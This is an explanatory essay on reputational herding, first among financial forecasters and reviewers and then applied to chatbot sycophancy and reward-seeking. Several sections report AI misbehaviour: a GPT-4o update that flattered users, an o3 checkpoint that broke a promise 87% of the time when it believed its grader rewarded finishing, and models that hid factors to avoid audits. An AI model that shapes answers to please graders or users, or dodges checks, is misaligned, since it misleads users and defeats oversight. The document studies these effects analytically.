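A trusting evaluator clearly increased honest reporting only at the milder prior, where trust makes honesty the better strategy. Most advisers reported honestly only when the question was uncertain enough and they knew the evaluator would take them at their word, which few advisers outside a laboratory can be sure of.

### Careers of analysts, fund managers and economists

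Professional forecasters can lose their jobs, so they have more at stake than the advisers in the experiment, who earned about €36. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) studied stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. In a 1998 working paper, Hong and colleagues reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones and tended to publish earlier.

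Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found a similar pattern among mutual-fund managers in 1999. Younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor performance, and they held more conventional portfolios. Both studies suggest that young professionals have good reason to stay close to what their peers do. Neither study had data on private evidence, however, so the conventional choices may partly reflect inexperience. A young analyst who knows little about a company would be right to rely heavily on others' views of it.

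Employers can also reward analysts for disagreeing with the consensus when they are more optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but so were analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus, after controlling for accuracy. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less for analysts covering shares that their own firm had underwritten. If many analysts respond to this incentive, their forecasts will err in the same direction because their employers like good news, not because each analyst wants to look competent.

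The evidence on economists is harder to reconcile with simple herding. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* used the year-end predictions of unemployment, national output and consumer prices that *Business Week* collected. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the sample ran from 1971 to 1992 and included 118 economists and 15 econometric models. Lamont found that as forecasters became older and more established, their predictions became more radical and significantly less accurate. If younger economists had been hiding good evidence, one would expect their elders' bolder forecasts to be more accurate. The decline in accuracy suggests instead that established forecasters exaggerated.

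Lamont's result may depend on publicity. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Tom Stark repeated the analysis with another survey, and his results contradicted Lamont's. *Business Week* printed forecasters' names, whereas the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey Stark used, keeps them anonymous. An economist has little reason to make a striking forecast for the sake of reputation if nobody will know who made it.

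More skilled stock analysts seem to make bolder forecasts. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to issue bold forecasts if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage. The bold forecasts were also more accurate than the rest. These results would be expected if contradicting the consensus is less risky for the reputations of able analysts, but also if those analysts simply had better evidence and reported it honestly.

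### Clustered forecasts and the overshoot test

Analysts who cover the same company often publish similar forecasts. They may be copying one another or may have read the same accounts. Honest forecasts also vary less than the private signals behind them. Suppose the public expectation is that a company will earn €2.00 a share, and analysts' private signals range from €1.60 to €2.80. If each signal is as reliable as the public expectation, honest analysts weight the two equally, and their forecasts range only from €1.80 to €2.40. A shared mistake doesn't prove herding either, because an unexpected recession can make every forecast too high at once.

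Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that compares each forecast with the consensus just before publication and with the earnings the company later reports. The test does not rely on how close together the forecasts are. An honest forecast is the analyst's best estimate, so the outcome should be equally likely to fall above or below it. This holds even for forecasts above the consensus, because the analyst already knew the consensus when making the estimate.

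Suppose the consensus is €2.00 and an analyst's best estimate is €2.20, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of €0.20. An honest forecast of €2.20 will turn out too high half the time. An analyst who herds might publish €2.10, which will be too high only 31% of the time. One who exaggerates might publish €2.30, which will be too high 69% of the time. For forecasts below the consensus, the test counts how often they are too low. The test statistic is the average of the two frequencies:

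S = ½ × [P(F > A | F > C) + P(F < A | F < C)]

F is the forecast, A is the actual outcome and C is the consensus. S is 0.5 when forecasts are honest, lower when forecasters herd and higher when they exaggerate.

Averaging the two rates protects the test against surprises that affect all forecasts. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, applied the test to 77,279 forecasts of German companies' earnings from 1994 to 2005. In 1998, 83% of forecasts were too high. Forecasts above the consensus overshot 86% of the time that year, while those below it undershot only 18.5% of the time. The shared surprise raised the first rate and lowered the second, so either alone would be misleading. Their average is 0.523.

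Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts exaggerate rather than herd, issuing forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues found the same in Germany, where S was 0.583 over the whole period and above 0.5 in every year. If all the German analysts exaggerated equally and their uncertainty was roughly normal, an S of 0.583 would mean that each forecast was about a fifth of a standard deviation beyond the analyst's best estimate. They exaggerated even about companies on the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young technology firms, during the dot-com bubble, when the popular view was that analysts were following one another.

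These results are strong evidence against the claim that professional forecasters generally herd. A minority may still herd, since S is an average over many analysts. Hong and colleagues' findings suggest that this minority may be inexperienced analysts, but Naujoks and colleagues found no relationship between experience and herding in Germany. Exaggeration was stronger where more analysts covered a company, with S rising from 0.564 for companies with up to 20 analysts to 0.610 for those with more than 45. Bernhardt and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in the United States, so the effect of competition remains unclear.

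The test also cannot detect an informational cascade, because an analyst who trusts the consensus over their own evidence still publishes an honest best estimate. An S of 0.5 or more therefore does not show that analysts reached their views independently.

Exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate, but it can improve the average. Suppose ten analysts share a public expectation of €2.00 and have independent signals that average €2.40, each as reliable as the public expectation. Their honest forecasts average €2.20, because each analyst gives half the weight to the same public figure. Pooling all the evidence, with the public figure counted once, would give about €2.36. If the analysts exaggerate enough to raise their average to €2.25, it moves closer to that pooled estimate. A listener who follows a single analyst should adjust that analyst's forecast back towards the consensus.

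### Noise that looks like strategy

Forecasters can produce an S above 0.5 without exaggerating on purpose, because they may overrate their own evidence or make random mistakes. A forecast that is too high by accident is more likely to be above both the consensus and the outcome, which raises S.

Random mistakes can also create the appearance of herding. A forecaster who was above the consensus and then revises downward may just be correcting a mistake, but some researchers treat such revisions as evidence of herding. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, modelled forecasters who ignore each other's forecasts and showed that common tests would still indicate herding. Forecasters who update their information only occasionally can produce the same false result. After allowing for such explanations, Clements found no support for herding in American economists' quarterly forecasts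 of inflation and growth from 1981 to 2013.

In recent work on currency forecasts, the evidence for herding depends heavily on the test used. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt examined forecasts of nine major currencies against the dollar, using data up to December 2024 and typically 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. When they related revisions to the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding, but only 44% gave a significant result when they used the previous consensus. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and most of the rest pointed to exaggeration. The overshoot test also tended to indicate exaggeration. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to differing views, noise and individual error.

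They also found that uncertainty had little effect on herding. But Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, had found that forecasters of economic growth exaggerated in most industrial economies, herded in a set of emerging markets, and tended to herd when uncertainty was high. The last result seems to conflict with the ball game, where a more uncertain state made advisers more honest. But a crisis may also make forecasters doubt their own methods, and in the theory advisers who are unsure of their ability have the most reason to conform.

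### Recommendations and brokerage mergers

Analysts may behave differently when they recommend shares than when they forecast earnings. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. Investors evidently learn more from dissent, which is what we would expect if analysts tend to herd. Jegadeesh and Kim also found more herding by analysts at large brokerages and on shares where recommendations differed little. Recommendations, unlike earnings forecasts, can't be checked against an exact figure published within months. That may leave analysts freer to go along with their peers, although Jegadeesh and Kim did not test this explanation.

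*Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, a separate study of earnings forecasts, uses brokerage mergers to test whether analysts have an incentive to herd. When two brokerages merge, a company that both covered may lose an analyst. In the study's game-theoretic model, having fewer forecasters makes forecasts more spread out if analysts want to match one another, and less spread out if they want to differ. The study finds strong evidence that analysts want to match. This conflicts with the overshoot results, and the conflict is hard to resolve because the two methods measure different things. The merger study infers an incentive from changes in spread and relies on its model being right, while the overshoot test measures bias in the published forecasts. An analyst could have some incentive to match the others and still, on balance, exaggerate their differences from them.

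### Experts who see one another's opinions

The clearest evidence that forecasters discount their private information comes from Estimize, a website where users post earnings forecasts. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* covers 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements by 471 firms between March 2012 and July 2014. Users could open a page showing earlier forecasts before posting their own. Those who did gave less weight to their private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate.

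Using an earlier forecast can make each forecaster more accurate but the group's average less accurate, even if no one is concerned about reputation. Suppose ten forecasters have independent errors with a variance of 1, so that the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.1. If each of them instead averages their own estimate with the same earlier forecast, which also has an independent error with a variance of 1, each forecaster's error variance falls to 0.5. But all ten answers now share the earlier forecast's error, so the error variance of the group's average rises to 0.275.

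Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion sways the others. They ran the experiment at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, on 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. All the reviewers had already submitted written reviews with scores from 1 to 6. For 755 papers, chosen at random, the researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to join in. They reversed the order for the other 789. They did not tell the reviewers about the experiment.

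Reviewers could ignore the request, but enough complied that the two groups differed greatly in who spoke first. The most favourable reviewer opened the discussion on 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second. The first speaker's initial score averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If reviewers herded on the opening opinion, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% of the second group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.122), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so a large effect in the expected direction is unlikely.

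The trial tested only speaking order, and its reviewers had already committed themselves in writing. That commitment may have protected them from the first speaker's influence, since earlier experiments found that the first proposal in a group discussion had extra influence. But in most of those experiments the first speakers had chosen to speak first, so they may have been more assertive people who would have dominated the discussion anyway.

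The ICML reviewers did move towards one another. The standard deviation of scores on a typical paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score barely changed. Reviewers who opened the discussion with low scores raised them while their colleagues lowered theirs, and the reverse happened when the opening reviewer had a high score. Reviewers may converge because discussion corrects misunderstandings or because they want to settle the matter. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Timothy Hofer and others that helps to separate the two explanations. Pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care and discussed their ratings. Discussion brought the members of each pair closer together, but no closer to reviewers in other pairs who had assessed the same care. If discussion had led each pair towards the right answer, the pairs should also have moved towards one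 another.

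## What reputation means for a language model

A language model has no career to protect, so anyone who applies the economic theory to it has to say whose reputation is at stake. A company may shape its model's answers to keep users. Training may favour answers that look good to whoever scores them, without anyone caring about reputation. Or the model may reason about how somebody will judge its answer.

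### Companies, training and models that reason about their judges

A company that sells a chatbot has a reputation in the ordinary sense, because users can switch to a rival they think is more reliable. This can distort the chatbot's answers without any intention in the model, if the company chooses between versions by measuring which one keeps users. OpenAI faced such a choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at the company. In trials, users preferred one candidate's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought this candidate flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

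In this episode, a company chose a model for its effect on users. Those users may have come back because they enjoyed the flattery, not because they thought the model was well informed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study, found that users both trusted and preferred sycophantic models, so the two motives are hard to separate in practice.

Training can have the same effect even if nobody at the company is thinking about keeping users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

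Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such rewards increases agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor proportional to exp(λr), where r is the answer's reward and λ measures how hard the training pushes. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that endorse the user's belief, and suppose that each of these scores g points more than any answer that corrects the user. After training, the share is

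p·exp(λg) / (p·exp(λg) + 1 − p)

If λg is 1, a model that endorsed the false belief 30% of the time will do so 54% of the time, while one that endorsed it 1% of the time will do so only 2.7% of the time. This kind of selection can happen only if the original model varies its answers and the scores favour the agreeing ones, but the model need not know that anyone is scoring it.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the idea with public reward models, on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on prompts where corrections scored higher. The economic theory may still describe the result of such selection, because training pushes a model towards what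 an adviser who wanted high scores would say. The result would resemble reputational herding if raters reward answers for seeming well informed, and plain sycophancy if they reward answers for agreeing with the user.

A model that reasons about its judge needs some representation of whoever scores its answers and a belief about what scores well, and its behaviour has to change with that belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the belief. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

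A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to its grader during training. These checkpoints had received no safety training, and released models may behave differently. A model like this could herd in the full economic sense if it believed its grader favoured the expected answer. However, the experiments tested coding style and honesty, not conformity.

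### Yes-or-no questions

The direction of the distortion depends on what the audience expects a competent source to say, whoever's reputation is at stake. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) studied this for news outlets when customers are unsure of the outlets' quality. In their model, the state of the world has two possible values, one more likely than the other. A high-quality outlet always reports the truth, while a low-quality outlet has a noisy signal and decides what to report.

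Suppose that the prior for "yes" is 70%, that the low-quality outlet's signal is right 80% of the time, and that a reader thinks the outlet equally likely to be of either quality. The high-quality outlet says "yes" 70% of the time. An honest low-quality outlet would say it only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because its errors more often turn a true "yes" into a "no" than the reverse. Hearing "yes" therefore raises the reader's belief in high quality from 50% to 53%, and hearing "no" lowers it to 44%. The reader thinks less of an outlet that contradicts the prior because low-quality outlets do so more often, not because the reader likes agreement.

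The low-quality outlet can therefore gain by saying "yes" against its own evidence. Suppose the reader never learns the truth. Once the outlet does this after about 21% of its "no" signals, it says "yes" exactly as often as the high-quality outlet, and it gains nothing by doing it more.

Verification (checking an answer against the truth after the adviser has given it) weakens the incentive. In this example, "no" is still the more likely answer after a "no" signal, at 63%, and a wrong report would prove that the outlet is low-quality. If readers trust its reports, the outlet does better by reporting honestly when they have more than about a 38% chance of learning the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when customers receive independent evidence about the true answer.

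### Estimates and the advertised standard

The incentive can reverse when a question calls for an estimate, as many questions to a chatbot do. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, start by observing that companies advertise what their models do best. A user with a legal question may know that a model excels at mathematics but not how good it is at law. The answer tells the user something about the law, but it is also some evidence of whether the model is as reliable there as advertised, and the company wants the user to conclude that it is.

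Suppose that a user asks what a legal claim is worth, and lets the chatbot know that they expect about €50,000. The user's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ = €50,000 and a standard deviation of €10,000. The model receives a signal s, equal to the true value plus a normally distributed error, and its best estimate is

μ + β(s − μ)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the signal is more precise. In Cheng and Reshidi's terms, the advertised precision, β_H, is the value of β for a model as good as advertised, and the domain precision, β_L, is its value for the actual model on this topic. If β_H is 0.9, β_L is 0.6 and the signal is €60,000, the actual model's honest estimate is €56,000, whereas the estimate from a model as good as advertised would be €59,000.

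The company decides in advance how the model will turn its honest estimates into answers. If T is the honest estimate's distance from the prior mean (€6,000 here), the model reports a distance of r(T). The report is sycophantic if |r(T)| < |T|, meaning it is closer to the user's belief than the honest estimate is. It is exaggerated if |r(T)| > |T|. The user knows the company's reporting rule but not whether the model is as good as advertised. After reading the answer, the user may check it and learn the true value.

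The company wants to maximise the user's expected log odds that the model is as good as advertised. This is the same as minimising a loss with three parts:

loss = KL + D₀ × E[c] + E[c × (r(T) − T)²] / (2v_H)

Here c is the probability that the user checks the report, and v_H is the variance of the truth around an answer from a model as good as advertised. The probability c may depend on the report.

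KL, the relative entropy, measures how much the distribution of the model's answers differs from the distribution that a model as good as advertised would produce. Honest estimates from a more precise model vary more, because they put less weight on the prior. In the example, their standard deviation would be about €9,500 at the advertised precision, but is only €7,700 at the domain precision. Answers far from the prior mean therefore suggest a more precise model. If both kinds of model were honest, an answer of €70,000 would raise the user's belief that the model is as good as advertised from 50% to 71%, while an answer of €50,000 would lower it to 45%.

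If the user never checked, honest answers would reduce the log odds by only 0.036 per question on average. Over a hundred separate questions, this would add up to a drop in probability from 50% to about 3%.

D₀ is the average damage that a check does to the reputation of a model that reports honestly:

D₀ = ½ × [v_L/v_H − 1 − ln(v_L/v_H)]

where v_L is the variance of the truth around the actual model's honest estimates. A less precise model's estimates tend to fall farther from the truth, and a check reveals this. In the example v_L is four times v_H, so D₀ is 0.81, and a check on average cuts the log odds by as much as a fall from 50% to 31%.

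The last part of the loss is the additional damage from distortion. The farther the company moves a report from the honest estimate, the larger the error that a check is likely to reveal.

### Uniform checking and exaggeration

If the user never checks, only the relative entropy matters. The company can reduce it to zero by stretching the model's answers until they are as widely spread as those of a model with the advertised precision. The variance of honest estimates is proportional to β, so the best rule multiplies every departure from the prior by

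√(β_H/β_L) = √(0.9/0.6) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

The honest €56,000 becomes about €57,300. The user can then learn nothing about the model's quality from its answers alone.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability a, the company cannot avoid checks by changing its answers, but it has a reason to distort them less. The best multiplier k now solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = a × β_L/(1 − β_H) × (k − 1)

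The left side is the gain from stretching the answers a little more, and the right side is the extra damage when the user checks. For the same honest estimate of €56,000, this gives:

| Share of answers the user checks | Multiplier | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.22 | €57,300 |
| 25% | 1.11 | €56,700 |
| 50% | 1.07 | €56,400 |
| 100% | 1.04 | €56,300 |

Checking reduces the company's exaggeration but never eliminates it, because the gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the damage from being caught is proportional to the square of its size. Cheng and Reshidi prove more generally that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy.

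Both this result and Gentzkow and Shapiro's follow from a weak source imitating a strong one. When there are only two possible answers, a weak source conforms to the prior because its noisy information would otherwise lead it to contradict the prior more often than a strong source does. When the source gives an estimate instead, it exaggerates, because a suitably cautious estimate would be closer to the prior than a strong source's usually is.

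### Checking surprises and sycophancy

Users may accept an answer they expected and check a surprising one more closely. If a model is less reliable than advertised, each check hurts its reputation even when it has answered honestly, so it has an incentive to avoid surprising answers.

The company still wants to imitate the advertised distribution of answers, but it now multiplies each answer's weight by exp(−D₀c). In the example, an answer the user is certain to check gets 0.45 times the weight of one the user never checks. This discount moves the company's target towards the user's belief, and if it is strong enough, some of the best answers are closer to that belief than the model's honest estimates are.

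Cheng and Reshidi give a condition that guarantees sycophancy. When checking rises steeply from a low rate for expected answers to a higher rate for surprising ones, the condition is that the difference between the two rates, multiplied by D₀, exceeds ½ ln(β_H/β_L). With precisions of 0.9 and 0.6, the difference must be more than about 25 percentage points. Sycophancy may also occur below that threshold.

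The pressure grows with the advertised precision, because checks become more revealing. In the limit of near-perfect advertised precision, the company chooses the reported distance y to minimise

c(y) × [v_L + (y − T)²]

Suppose the user checks 20% of answers that match the expected €50,000, and this rate rises by 2 percentage points for every €1,000 by which an answer differs from that figure. The honest answer of €56,000 would be checked 32% of the time. The company does best to have the model say about €54,600, which lowers the chance of a check to about 29% but understates the honest answer by about €1,400.

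A model may be sycophantic about some answers and exaggerate others. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's numerical examples, the advertised precision is 0.97, the domain precision is 0.3, and the chance that the user checks an answer rises from zero when it matches the user's belief to 25% when it is far from that belief. The best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's honest estimates. It exaggerates the rest, which are already so far from the user's belief that moving a little farther barely raises the chance of a check. If the user instead checked a quarter of all answers, regardless of how surprising they were, the company would exaggerate every answer by 19%.

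This behaviour is sycophancy, since answers move towards what the user believes, but it comes from the same incentive as reputational herding rather than from a reward for agreeing. If several companies advertise high precision and their users check surprising answers more often, their chatbots may all lean towards a user's belief without copying one another. A user who takes the answers at face value will then see more support for that belief than the evidence warrants.

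In principle, users could undo much of the distortion. Cheng and Reshidi assume that the reporting rule preserves the order of the honest estimates, so anyone who knew the rule and the model's precision could convert an answer back to the honest estimate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the economist who kept shading an inflation forecast could not commit to a fixed rule and so could communicate only coarse information. A company that fixes its rule in training can leave more information in the answers, but only for users who know how to convert them back.

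### A judge who chooses between two answers

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, as in most classical models, the adviser's reward depends directly on what the audience believes about the adviser. Raters who compare two answers, however, have to pick one even when they think the two are equally good. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows that this forced choice can make honesty possible where a reward tied directly to belief would not.

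Their model has a judge and two speakers, an expert who knows the state exactly and a quack who knows nothing about it. Each speaker wants only to be chosen, while the judge wants to choose the expert. In the application to AI, the expert represents a chatbot with access to the sources or tools a question requires, and the quack represents one that can only produce a plausible answer.

The state is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1. The judge's private signal is the state plus an error that is equally likely to be any value between −e and e. The speakers send their answers simultaneously. An answer is consistent with the judge's signal if the two differ by at most e.

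Suppose the expert tells the truth and the quack picks an answer at random from the whole range. The expert's answer is always consistent with the judge's evidence. If the quack's is not, the judge knows to choose the expert. If both are consistent, the evidence favours neither speaker, and the judge may choose either.

How the judge breaks these ties determines whether the quack has a reason to pander to the prior. Answers near the middle of the range are more likely to be consistent with whatever signal the judge receives. If e is 0.5, an answer of 0 is consistent half the time and an answer of 1 only a quarter of the time. A judge who tosses a coin would therefore choose a quack who says 0 twice as often as one who says 1, and the quack would stick to the middle. To remove this incentive, the judge has to favour more extreme answers when both are consistent:

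| Quack's answer | Chance that it is consistent | Chance of selection if the judge tosses a coin | Share of consistent answers the judge must select to remove the incentive | Resulting chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

Under this rule, every answer is equally good for the quack, so the quack is willing to use the whole range. The expert does best by telling the truth, because only the true answer is certain to pass the judge's test. The judge picks the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of questioning the speakers, including a debate between them, could do better in this setting.

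Ottaviani and Sørensen's result that truthful reporting usually fails does not apply here because the judge can treat two equally credible speakers differently. If a training method instead gave each answer a reward equal to the judge's belief that its source was informed, equally credible answers would receive the same reward. This would be equivalent to choosing between them by tossing a coin, and the incentive to pander would return.

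Actual raters may break ties in the opposite direction from the one honesty requires. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Mrinank Sharma and others that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. If raters do this when undecided, an uninformed model has even more reason to pander than it would if they tossed a coin.

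The quack may also pander when the judge starts out favouring one speaker. Suppose the judge thinks speaker 1 has a 60% chance of being the expert, and e is again 0.5. In Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium, speaker 1, if a quack, gives only answers between about −0.67 and 0.67, while speaker 2, if a quack, still uses the whole range. A famous chatbot that lacks the necessary information should therefore make more conventional guesses than an obscure one. The quack also avoids extreme answers when true answers are concentrated near the middle.

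### How well the assumptions fit chatbots

Cheng and Reshidi's assumption that a company commits itself to a reporting rule is partly realistic. Companies shape a model's general behaviour in training and cannot weigh each answer when a user asks a question. But they seldom know exactly what rule they have created. For example, OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy when the company launched the April 2025 update. If companies keep the versions that retain the most users, they may still end up close to the best rule without anyone calculating it.

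Users are even less likely to know the rule. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, includes a simple model of the consequences. Two users with opposite beliefs consult an AI system that leans towards each user's belief. If both correctly anticipate its sycophancy, they correct for it on average, and the advice brings their beliefs closer together. If they underestimate it, their beliefs converge less, because each mistakes some of the flattery for evidence.

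The assumption of exactly one expert is harder to defend for chatbots, since two systems may both have looked up the answer or both be guessing. The assumption also means that a listener can learn little about agreement from Hörner and Onuchic's main model, because a quack who picks at random from a continuous range almost never gives the same answer as the expert. A more general version lets both speakers have evidence if the less informed speaker's signal is a degraded copy of the other's. Their proof of honesty does not extend to speakers with separate noisy signals, a case that may better describe chatbots that searched different sources.

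Both theories also assume that the person who judges the answers applies Bayes' rule correctly. The evaluators in the ball game failed to do this even in a simple setting, where they tended to mistake accuracy for honesty. Cheng and Reshidi do not assume that users check answers rationally, and they find that checking surprising answers more often is sometimes a mistake. If models report honestly and the user only wants an accurate estimate, a surprising answer is more likely to come from a good model, so checking it is less worthwhile. Checking surprising answers more often makes sense if the stakes rise with the surprise, as they do for an employee who will be blamed for a mistake only if they departed from the usual practice.

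People do vary how often they check answers, but it is less clear that surprise is the main reason. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants said they checked more when an error would have worse consequences. One reported checking more when answers seemed illogical, and several deliberately skipped checks on simple facts and unimportant questions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded which links people opened and what they searched for, and found that checking changed with the way the system displayed its uncertainty. Neither study shows how much more often people check an answer the further it is from what they already believe, and Cheng and Reshidi's prediction of sycophancy depends on that relationship.

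### Predictions and tests on real models

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) provides the closest test of whether the pattern of checking changes what models report. Five language models reported the factors behind outcomes in repeated games, with feedback after each round. When reporting more raised the chance of an audit, the models more often gave zero weight to factors that mattered, and their reports became less accurate overall. The effect was clearer in the two strongest models when the games lasted longer. The paper presents these results as evidence about the direction of the effect, not as proof that the models had found the best strategy. They support the idea that models can learn to avoid reports that attract checks. The games did not involve a user's prior belief, so they do not test whether such checking makes models sycophantic.

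Cheng and Reshidi also predict that sycophancy will vary by topic, and existing evidence partly fits. They cite a study in which models adopted a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. Their theory predicts little sycophancy in elementary mathematics if models are close to their advertised precision there. But Shapira and colleagues' account of training makes the same prediction, because training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that almost never gives a wrong answer.

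The two explanations differ more clearly on topics about which a model knows almost nothing. Cheng and Reshidi predict that sycophancy will fade there, because a model whose honest answers all lie close to the prior has to exaggerate to resemble a better one. If training simply amplifies agreeable answers, it should be able to produce more sycophancy on these topics, since the model's original answers are likely to vary more. A researcher could also test the explanations by changing how often users check expected and surprising answers while keeping the reward for agreement the same. Cheng and Reshidi's theory implies that a model trained on users who check everything equally often should exaggerate.

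Hörner and Onuchic present their predictions about chatbots as testable but do not test them. An experiment could vary the reputation that raters see beside each system's name and measure whether systems that lack the relevant information give more conventional answers when raters already trust them. The systems would need to train on the raters' choices, or at least receive feedback from the raters, because a label that only the raters see cannot otherwise affect the systems' answers.

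## Sycophancy: agreement with the user

If users mainly check the answers that surprise them, a company has a reason to keep its chatbot's answers close to what users already believe. People also reward agreement more directly, by preferring answers that support their views. In both cases the answer depends on who is asking, so a user who consults several chatbots may hear their own opinion from all of them.

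### Answers, approval and flattery

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several kinds of behaviour. A chatbot may change a factual answer, as when it drops a correct diagnosis because the user objects. It may approve of the user's conduct, as when it tells someone who lied to a friend that they did the right thing. It may also flatter the user's intelligence or character. Flattery need not affect the rest of the answer, since a chatbot can call a question brilliant and then answer it correctly. A chatbot can also give in to every objection while being curt.

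*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical mistake. Only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and one covered subtler deference of that kind. Tests of different behaviours can rank the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which measures how often a model gives in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures how far models protect a user's self-image when giving advice.

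Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but they often disagreed about which behaviours qualified. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects received the highest average rating. Siding with a user's position scored about 1.2, whether openly or through selective framing. For behaviour directed at the user personally, open flattery and validation averaged 1.15, while softened feedback and a deferential tone averaged only 0.14.

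Approval of a user's conduct is hard to test because there is often no agreed right answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes how ELEPHANT avoids this problem by using 1,591 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One post in each pair tells the story from the original poster's side, and the other retells it from the other party's side. If both versions contain the same facts, a model that says the narrator was not in the wrong in either post is siding with whoever is asking.

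### When an adviser should move towards the user

Users sometimes know more than the chatbot, and a rational adviser would take their opinion into account. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the chatbot's own evidence makes A 60% likely. The user, a pharmacist who is right about such questions 80% of the time, says B. If the pharmacist's evidence is independent of the chatbot's given the correct answer, Bayes' rule divides the odds of A by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The probability of A falls to 27%, and the chatbot should switch to B. If the chatbot's own evidence had made A 95% likely, the pharmacist's opinion would have lowered that only to 83%, and the chatbot should have kept its answer.

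This gives an exact measure of sycophancy. With both terms measured in the direction of the user's answer B,

excess shift = change in log odds − log [P(user says B | B) / P(user says B | A)]

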